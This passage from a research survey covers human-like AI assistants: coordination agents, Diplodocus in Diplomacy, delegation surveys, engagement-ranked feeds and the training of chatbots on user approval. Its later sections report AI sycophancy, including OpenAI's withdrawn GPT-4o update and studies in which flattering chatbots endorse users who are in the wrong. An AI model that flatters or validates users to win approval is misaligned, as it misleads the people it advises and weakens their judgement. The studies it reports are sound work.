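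The researchers tested imitating agents only in simulation, with a second imitator standing in for the person. The imitating agents generally did better than agents that had never encountered human play, but worse than the agent that had learned to work with an imitator. The ranking is likely to be the same with real people, because imitators seldom outperform the people they copy, and in some kitchens real players scored significantly more with the best agent than pairs of people did with each other.

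The differences were smaller with people than in simulation, and Carroll and colleagues suggest this is because people adapt. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents trained without human data would only go round in one direction and kept colliding with their partners until the partners gave way. A person can learn to step aside, but the simulated partner could not learn during a game.

Later work found that an agent can learn to cope with human limits without any data on humans. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained 32 artificial partners separately and saved a copy of each when it was untrained, half-trained and fully trained. They then trained an agent with all of these copies. In a study with 114 people, it delivered more soups than an agent that had practised with a model that imitated humans, and people preferred it. Including the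 less skilled copies more than doubled the agent's average deliveries with a simulated human partner, from 4.7 for a version that had practised only with experts to 10.6.

This was not a strong test of human data, because the imitator had learned from only half of the five games recorded in each kitchen. People also cared about more than the score. They preferred the agent that had practised with the imitator to one that had practised with a group of AI partners, although the two agents did not differ significantly in how many deliveries they made.

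The agents in these studies had trained in the same kitchens they were tested in. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, varied both the partners and the kitchens during training. They also trained their agent to predict what would happen next, which requires anticipating its partner. In two kitchens new to the agent, 73 people scored higher with it than with any of five other agents, and found it more adaptable and less frustrating. The agent's internal state contained information about how skilled its partner was, although nobody had given it a theory of human memory or planning.

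These agents did well by allowing for a partner's limits without sharing them, as the best partners did in the chess simulations. But the game's rules fixed every player's goal in advance. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a partner who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup. An agent trained by Strouse and colleagues' method keeps adding onions, which ruins the soup and earns nothing. Strouse and colleagues warn that their method does not guarantee that an agent serves its partner's preferences or welfare.

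### Planning that stays close to human play

Players can misunderstand a partner in many more ways in Diplomacy, a board game about conquering Europe. Seven players move at the same time and compete for 34 supply centres. They need one another's help to win, but in the version that researchers used, they can communicate only through their moves, so even a good plan fails if the intended ally doesn't recognise it.

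*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) introduced a way to plan without straying far from human play. A network first learns from recorded games how likely people are to make each move *a*, written τ(*a*). The program then estimates the value *Q*(*a*) of each move, given what the other players are likely to do. It revises its predictions for every player in turn until the probabilities settle at

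$$\pi(a)=\frac{\tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}}{\sum_{a'}\tau(a')\,e^{Q(a')/\lambda}}$$

This is the formula that described the commuter's habit, with human play as the default and 1/λ in place of β. λ controls how much value the program will give up to stay close to human play. When λ is very large, the program purely imitates human play, and when λ is near zero, it picks the move with the highest value.

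Suppose people choose a familiar move 80% of the time and a better one 20% of the time, and the better move raises the expected score by five percentage points.

| λ | Chance that the program picks the better move |
|---|---|
| Very large | 20% |
| 1 | 21% |
| 0.1 | 29% |
| 0.01 | 97% |

If a third move were just as good as the better of the first two, but people chose it only once in 10,000 games, the program would be 2,000 times as likely to choose the familiar one, whatever the value of λ. So even with a small λ, the program keeps to human conventions when they don't lower its score, but drops human errors that do. With λ at 0.1, the program predicted people's moves as accurately as the pure imitator did and scored much higher.

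*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes Diplodocus, an agent built with this method. When planning, Diplodocus allows for players with several values of λ, from 0.0001 to 0.1, because some people stick to familiar moves more than others. After the opening turn, it chooses its own moves with λ at 0.0001, so it hardly restricts itself to the human habits it expects from other players.

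Bakhtin and colleagues tested two versions of Diplodocus and two other agents in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six people, who did not know which player was the agent. An average player would score about 14%.

| Agent | Average score in 50 games |
|---|---|
| Diplodocus, trained closer to human play | 27% |
| Diplodocus, trained with more freedom | 26% |
| Agent trained to do well against imitators of people | 23% |
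| Agent trained only with copies of itself | 13% |

Among players with at least five games, the two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third. The standard errors were three to four points, so Bakhtin and colleagues do not claim that Diplodocus is better than the best human players or clearly better than the third agent. Three experts reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and as the one they would most like to work with.

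No pure imitator took part in the tournament. In separate games among AI agents, an imitator scored 6%, and the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29%. The imitator's older network may explain some of that gap.

Diplodocus played to win, usually at the expense of the human players, so its results don't directly show how well it would serve a user. An assistant could still use the same formula to keep a user's way of doing things unless a change would benefit her enough. For example, it would file her papers in her own odd order but correct an expensive mistake in her tax return. To do this, it needs *Q*, the value of each action to her. Diplomacy's scoring rules supply that value, but an assistant would have to infer it or ask her.

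### Assistants that take sides

An assistant can also be like its user by sharing her opinions. *Biased AI Improves Human Decision-Making But Reduces Trust* reports randomised trials in which 2,500 participants evaluated information with the help of GPT-4o. Some versions of the model had a political slant and others were neutral. With the slanted versions, people performed better, engaged more with the task, and showed less bias in their evaluations than with the neutral ones. The benefits were larger when the assistant's views opposed theirs.

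People underestimated how much the slanted assistants helped them and overestimated how much the neutral ones did. A company that chose between the two kinds based on users' trust could therefore pick the less helpful one. The gap between perceived and actual help closed when people worked with two assistants, one on either side of their own position.

These trials are not evidence for copying a user's cognitive limits, because a slant affects which conclusions an assistant favours, while a limit affects how much information it can use. In the earlier example, Ann became 84% sure that a defendant was innocent and stopped before reading two reports of his guilt. An assistant that copied her limit would stop there too. One with the opposite slant would probably show her the two reports, and if she read them, her confidence in his innocence would fall to 50%. An assistant that shared her slant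 might look for more evidence of innocence, which would be worse for her than stopping.

The slanted assistants may have helped because disagreement made people think harder. The trials were designed around the concern that neutral assistants encourage people to accept answers without much thought. This benefit depends on the person making the final decision, so it would disappear if the assistant acted alone.

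### Do people want an assistant that reasons as they do?

Keswani and colleagues argue that some people will let an AI act for them in important matters only if it reasons as they would. They do not claim that such an AI always makes the best decisions. Because they knew of no earlier study that had asked people about this directly, they surveyed 150 adults in the United States about three imaginary kinds of AI:

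- **Process-hidden AI** cannot accurately explain how it reached its answer.
- **Machine-reasoning AI** explains itself accurately, but its reasoning can feel foreign and differs greatly from the participant's own.
- **Human-reasoning AI** explains itself accurately and follows the approach of "a thoughtful, informed person".

The researchers told participants to assume that all three were equally accurate. When asked whether they could imagine any situation in which they would prefer the human-reasoning AI, 86.6% said yes, though this was easy to agree to because one situation was enough. Participants then chose among the three, or stated no preference, for each of 16 specific tasks. A statistically significant majority chose human reasoning for five tasks, including advising on a moral dilemma, allocating scarce medical treatment, deciding on bail or parole, and selecting military targets.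 Participants tended to prefer machine reasoning for finding software faults, spotting credit-card fraud and comparing the statistical risks of investments.

The wording matters because someone who is thoughtful and informed has not forgotten where the phone is or stopped after three hotel reviews. Later questions were about an AI that decides as the participant would "with sufficient time and information", which is close to the definition of endorsed reasoning. The survey therefore supports AI that follows the user's endorsed reasoning, but not AI that copies the user's mistakes.

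Other answers were consistent with this. Participants rated how desirable several qualities would be in an AI that controls a self-driving car in an unavoidable accident or decides who gets a donated kidney. About half considered it essential or very desirable that the AI decide as they would with enough time and information. More than half said the same about the AI correcting systematic errors they would be prone to make.

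Keswani and colleagues also asked how much each quality would increase trust in an AI when the stakes were low and when they were high. The table shows the average difference on a scale from 0 to 5.

| Quality of the AI | Extra effect on trust when stakes are high |
|---|---|
| Gives a clear explanation that is easy to understand | 0.80 |
| Corrects errors the participant would be prone to | 0.76 |
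| Applies its decision strategy accurately and reliably | 0.65 |
| Lets the participant adjust how it decides | 0.55 |
| Decides as the participant would with enough time and information | 0.37 |

All five became more important, but the participant's own way of deciding gained the least, and error correction gained about twice as much. The survey has weaknesses as a measure of what people want from real products. Its scenarios were imaginary, and most participants have probably never had to decide who should receive a kidney. Describing reasoning as "foreign" may also put people off, however well the reasoning works.

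An assistant can also give human-sounding reasons that played no part in its decision. Keswani and colleagues cite evidence that the reasoning that language models write out often differs from the computation behind their answers. Participants wanted truthful explanations, but current methods mostly cannot guarantee them.

Keswani and colleagues answer the objection that neural networks already think like brains by citing recent studies that found large differences between how networks and people represent ideas. They also address the objection that trust should depend only on performance. They agree that accuracy is among the most important criteria, but argue that in some settings people will still refuse an accurate system whose reasoning they do not share, and so will not benefit from its accuracy.

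Critics also say that learning how one person reasons would take too much data. Keswani and colleagues suggest starting with narrow tasks and asking people to explain their choices, because an explanation can contain more information than the choice alone. They accept that people sometimes give inaccurate explanations.

The most serious objection is that human-like reasoning could make an AI less accurate. Keswani and colleagues reply by citing a model of kidney allocation from *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025). The model assumes that people choose between two patients by simplifying each fact about them and then combining the simplified facts. For example, some people care only whether a patient has any dependants, so they treat a parent of three the same as a parent of one. Some then choose by tallying the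 facts that favour each patient. The model learns each person's rules from their choices and is at least as accurate as earlier models.

But "accuracy" here means predicting which patient a person will choose, so it does not show that an AI using the same rules would choose well. A doctor who ignores the number of dependants to save effort might, on reflection, want an assistant to consider it, and a model that copied her shortcut would leave it out.

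### Handing over the choice

People are much more willing to let an assistant do a task than make the final decision. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) cites a survey of 25,590 people in which 74% would delegate routine shopping tasks but only about one in ten would let an AI complete a purchase on its own. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), 289 American adults considered 45 everyday and work scenarios. Many wanted an AI to do large parts of a task while they kept oversight, approval or the final say. Those who worried about losing personal fulfilment wanted less automation.

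People can want the final say over an assistant's choices without wanting it to choose as they would. A shopper may want to approve every purchase because she fears being cheated, and still be glad if the assistant compares prices more patiently than she would. People may also want different things from an assistant that advises them than from one that acts for them. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that people often seek information that confirms their beliefs but may also use advice to explore alternatives. It adds that, according to economic theories of delegation, shared goals matter when someone cannot fully monitor the agent acting for them.

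An assistant that does not copy its user may have biases of its own. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) tested AI agents on consumer choices and found that superficial cues easily swayed them. If a user ignores "bestseller" labels and her agent does not, the agent would choose better by copying her, and better still by comparing the products properly.

People are also poor judges of when to delegate. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants handed over more decisions when they believed the AI was accurate, but they changed this belief only about half as much as the evidence justified. For example, someone whose confidence should have risen from 60% to 80% would typically have reached only about 70%. People who update this way will be slow to rely on a good assistant, and they may take just as long to stop using a bad one.

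Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment found a similar problem. Before the second round of choices, participants chose between an AI agent that worked from their earlier choices and one that worked from their written instructions. Of the participants for whom one agent was more accurate, only 56% picked it, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance.

The experiment also shows that a personal agent may need to know little to imitate someone's choices between gambles, though its imitation is still far from perfect.

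| What the agent knew about the person | Later choices it matched |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Instructions the person wrote | 71% |
| Two of the person's harder choices | About 71% |
| Instructions an AI wrote from all 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

People's instructions were much shorter than the AI's and often used words such as "highest" and "chance", while the AI used "expected" and "value" more. A standard economic model that describes each person's attitude to risk with a single number matched 75% of choices, about as many as the best agent. In this experiment, a language model had no clear advantage over a simple formula at copying people's attitudes to risk.

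When a user's written instructions and her observed behavior pointed to different choices, the agent's choice depended on the underlying model. Claude Opus 4.5 followed the written instructions 67% of the time, and GPT-5.4 49%. A user who switched between them could unintentionally change how much weight her agent gives to what she says and what she does.

It is harder to tell from these results whether people want an agent to copy their attitude to risk. Some indirect evidence comes from military medics, who must decide how much danger to accept to reach a patient. According to research that Keswani and colleagues cite, medics would let a colleague with a different risk tolerance decide for them, as long as that tolerance was within the range their profession accepts. But medics who ignored which group a patient belonged to were often unwilling to delegate to someone who favoured their own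 group. The medics seem to have tolerated a different level of caution but insisted on a shared principle.

The survey participants who wanted machine reasoning to compare investments may still have wanted to judge the risks themselves. The cautious saver, for example, could want a machine to calculate that stocks have a 13% chance of losing money over ten years, but want to decide for herself whether that chance is too high.

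Ellis and Huang's method of scoring agents leaves the same question open. Suppose a participant writes "always take the higher average payout" and then, in the second round, takes a smaller but safer prize. An agent that followed her instructions would lose a point for not matching her choice, even though the instructions may describe how she wants to choose and the safer prize may have been a lapse. Alternatively, she may have discovered that she dislikes risk more than she thought. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preferences can be unclear when words and choices conflict. A more direct test would show participants these conflicts and ask which choice they want an agent to make next time.

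## Deployed systems trained on what people choose

Ellis and Huang could ask their participants for written instructions as well as choices. But social media feeds and chatbots with hundreds of millions of users have been trained largely on quick reactions, such as a reply, a pause over a post or a thumbs-up. These systems show what can happen when such reactions are taken as evidence of what people want.

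### Crisps and salad

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a social media company to the host of a party. A guest has eaten nearly all the potato crisps. The host may conclude that she loves them and refill the bowl, when she would rather he moved it out of reach. If she had finished a bowl of salad, refilling it would probably be right.

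Their model gives each user an impulsive self and a reflective self. Each video appeals to the impulsive self with probability *p*, in which case the user goes straight on to the next. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to leave. While the reflective self is interested, it gets an average value *v* from each video, and after each one it stays interested with probability *q*. Every video takes time she could have spent on something else worth *W*.

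On average, she watches 1/(1 − *q*) videos before the reflective self has had enough. The impulsive self then keeps her there for another *p*/(1 − *p*). The expected number of videos *T* and her expected net benefit *S* are therefore

$$T=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad S=\frac{v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}$$

The reflective self knows roughly what a visit is worth, so she doesn't open the app if *S* would be negative. Suppose *v* is 1.6 and *W* is 1.

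| Feed | *q* | *p* | Videos watched | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Holds her interest for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 4.8 |
| More tempting | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 2 |
| Very tempting | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 0 |
| Slightly more tempting still | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

A company that only counts videos cannot tell the second feed from the fourth, because she watches eight videos either way. If it keeps making the feed more tempting, it sees her visits get longer until she suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when temptation is the only thing the company can change, the level that keeps her watching longest leaves her with no benefit.

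Tempting videos are sometimes better videos. If *v* rises with temptation, as 1.6 + 0.8*p*, her benefit increases from 3 to 4 as *p* goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls to zero at a *p* of about 0.87. More engagement is good for her up to a point, but the company cannot find that point from engagement alone.

The company in this model wants only to benefit its users, so advertising is not needed to explain the harm. But the model equates the user's interest with the judgement of her reflective self. It also doesn't derive the impulsive self from any limit on memory or computation, so it describes a conflict within a person more than a mind making the best of its resources. The feed also does more than copy her, because it selects videos that tempt her more than those she would have found herself. Gorman and Armstrong saw this danger in mistaking a bias for a value.

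### What Twitter showed people and what they wanted

In April 2023, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a tweet and lingering on it for at least two minutes. Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested the ranking with 806 American users in February 2023 and reported the results in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked timeline and covered the page so that the person could not read them yet. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

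Comparing the ranked tweets with the recent ones helps separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of people's choices about whom to follow. The table shows the differences in units of the standard deviation, a measure of how much the recent tweets varied among themselves.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
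| Hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranking than with a chronological list. But participants wanted the ranked tweets only slightly more than the chronological ones overall, and they wanted the ranked political tweets less.

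Milli and colleagues then built a third list for each person from the ten tweets that the person most wanted out of about twenty. These were less angry and less partisan. But partisanship fell almost entirely because the list dropped tweets by the other political side, and hostility towards that side stayed about the same. Using people's considered answers therefore kept one of the biases that critics blame on the ranking. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell without any increase in tweets from the reader's own side. This is a limited test of what people would ask for, because they chose from only about twenty tweets, half of them picked for engagement.

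In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults arranged their own news feeds. Their feeds resembled an engagement-maximising feed less than random feeds did, but participants still saw about as much news from the other political side. How a system asks people what they want also matters. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), 48% of participants preferred a feed based on an interview about what they wanted, and 29% preferred the baseline feed. When participants used a more structured manual method instead, 33% preferred the resulting feed and 28% preferred the baseline.

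A feed can also change the choices it later learns from. In a 2023 experiment on X (formerly Twitter), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned active American users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Switching to the ranked feed increased engagement and moved political opinions in a conservative direction, but switching away from it had no comparable effect. One likely reason is that the ranking had led people to follow new accounts, which they kept following afterwards. If so, the recent tweets in the earlier audit already reflected the ranking to some extent, and the audit may have underestimated the ranking's influence.

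Studies like these can detect effects on real users, which no laboratory game can do, but they cannot show that a system caused those effects by copying people's cognitive limits. A company also sells more advertising when visits are longer, so it might choose the same ranking even if it knew that users regretted the time. And engagement would be a poor measure of what people want even if they never acted on impulse, since they sometimes reply to a tweet only to correct it. To separate these explanations, a company would have to keep its advertising and data the same and change only how it interprets impulsive choices.

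### How approval becomes flattery

Developers train chatbots partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, one or more reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If users' ratings are among the signals, users' mild preference for agreement can have a large effect on the model.

Suppose a chatbot flatters the user in 20% of its answers and is frank in the rest. Users approve of 70% of the flattering answers and 60% of the frank ones. Training often includes a penalty for moving away from the original behaviour, so the formula for the commuter's habit applies again, with λ as the size of the penalty. When λ is 0.1, the trained chatbot flatters in 40% of its answers. When λ is 0.02, it flatters in 97%, even though users liked flattery only a little more than frankness.

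On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. It later withdrew the update because the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

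Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt the model was slightly off. But none of the tests required for release measured flattery, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, so the company released it, then began to withdraw it three days later. Users' approval had helped train the model and then helped the company decide whether it was ready, so a flaw in what users approved of could go undetected at both stages.

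This is one company's explanation of its own mistake, and it released several changes at once, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed. Not every user objected to the flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, a 2026 study of users' discussions, found serious concern in about 9% of the discussions, while some other users valued the chatbot's validation as a form of therapy.

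### What flattering advice does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that eleven language models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from an online forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

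In one of the paper's three experiments, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those with a flattering chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than those with a critical one, and half a point less willing to make amends. Those with the flattering chatbot also trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again.

The size of these effects is hard to interpret because the comparison chatbot was far from neutral. According to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), its instructions were to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the difference may therefore come from people accepting its criticism.

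*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a flattering chatbot with a neutral one. When 1,099 people discussed a conflict, those with the flattering chatbot blamed the other person no more than those with the neutral one did. A longer experiment assigned 1,364 people to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations with it over three weeks. Users of the flattering chatbot ended up slightly less satisfied with their social lives than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent as much time with other people. They also came to feel almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people around them.

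Another 500 people tried all three styles, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering chatbot. Those who did tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. A company that learned only from people's choices would conclude that it should flatter them, and would miss their reasons for choosing.

The best evidence that flattering advice can still be helpful comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). About 1,500 people were given a selection from 30 tasks, such as investing money, sharing it with a stranger or forecasting a company's earnings. Participants said which way they were leaning, and then either decided alone or talked to a chatbot first. The chatbot was flattering, and 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. Yet among people who had leaned in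 opposite directions, those who talked to the chatbot ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who decided alone. They were also more accurate in tasks with a right answer. Most of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected the chatbot to move people's decisions further apart.

This may be because the other 38% of the considerations included points that participants had overlooked. People can also allow for flattery they have come to expect. If a chatbot usually gives six supporting arguments out of ten, a user who knows this can take five as a warning. Consistent with this, the chatbot brought frequent AI users closer together than it did others. A version told to be more flattering had a weaker effect, but its users still ended up no further apart than people who had decided alone.

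Conlon and Schwardmann's participants also found the more flattering version less useful and less enjoyable, which seems to conflict with the other study, where most participants chose flattery. Both results make sense if people like some flattery but dislike more than they are used to. The studies probably found opposite effects on judgement because their tasks differed. A chatbot can supply missing facts about an investment, but in a quarrel it has only one side's account. In the trials of politically slanted assistants, people likewise gained most from an assistant that disagreed with them.

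None of these chatbots copied its users' cognitive limits. An assistant that imitated people in a quarrel would predict which of them would apologise, whereas a flattering assistant tells them they don't need to.

### Training that reflects human perception

A human bias can also enter the training process itself, and one line of research suggests that it may help there. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, start from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people evaluate gambles. People tend to give too much weight to extreme outcomes and too little to typical ones. If *a* is the true probability of doing at least as well as some gain, a common formula for the probability people perceive is

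$$\Omega(a)=\frac{a^{\gamma}}{\big(a^{\gamma}+(1-a)^{\gamma}\big)^{1/\gamma}}$$

A person with a γ of 1 perceives probabilities accurately, but most people have a lower γ. When γ is 0.6, a 1% chance of the top prize feels like nearly 6%, and an 80% chance of winning something feels like 60%.

Liu and colleagues use this to explain why models usually learn better, though more slowly, from answers they write during training than from a fixed collection that other models wrote earlier. According to the paper, a model trained for people should learn from its possible answers in proportion to how probable people perceive them to be, and its own fresh answers come closer to these proportions than an old collection does. Standard methods also clip the training signal, limiting how strongly an update can respond to a large change in the probability of a word. Engineers introduced clipping to keep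 training stable, but Liu and colleagues prove that it is a special case of sampling that reflects how people distort probabilities.

They therefore add two steps to existing training methods, so that a fixed collection can work as well as fresh answers.

1. Training compares the model with a reference copy of itself. Every few steps, the developers replace this copy with a recent version of the model.
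2. For each word or part of a word, they divide the model's probability by the reference copy's. They keep this ratio between 0.22 and 4.48 before calculating how to change the model. If a word has gone from 1% to 5%, for example, the ratio is 5, so training stops pushing that word up.

In tests of following instructions, a model trained on its own fresh answers beat a stronger model 1.3 to 1.6 times as often as a model trained on a fixed collection did. With the two extra steps, training on the fixed collection worked just as well, and for one method it was more than six times faster than training on fresh answers. On mathematics problems, a small model trained with new answers collected 64 times less often still got 59% right, the same as with standard training. Even with the extra steps, results were worse when the fixed collection consisted of answers the original model would have been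 very unlikely to write.

It is less clear that human perception explains the success. Most of the improvement came from updating the reference copy, which doesn't distort any probabilities. Liu and colleagues took the shape of the distortion from experiments with money and did not measure how people perceive a chatbot's possible answers. Another language model judged the instruction tests, so the results don't show that the method served people better. The correctness of a mathematical answer doesn't depend on how anyone perceives it. Liu and colleagues suggest that the bias may still help because the model reasons in human language, but the two steps may simply make training more efficient.

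Even if their explanation is right, a human-like training signal doesn't necessarily lead to human-like decisions. The distortion affects how much a model learns from each example, but it doesn't teach the model to misjudge chances. Suppose a user has a γ of 0.6 and every pound is worth the same to her. She would pay up to about £575 for a ticket with a 1% chance of winning £10,000, and so would an assistant that imitated her. An assistant trained by this method could still work out that the ticket is worth £100 on average.
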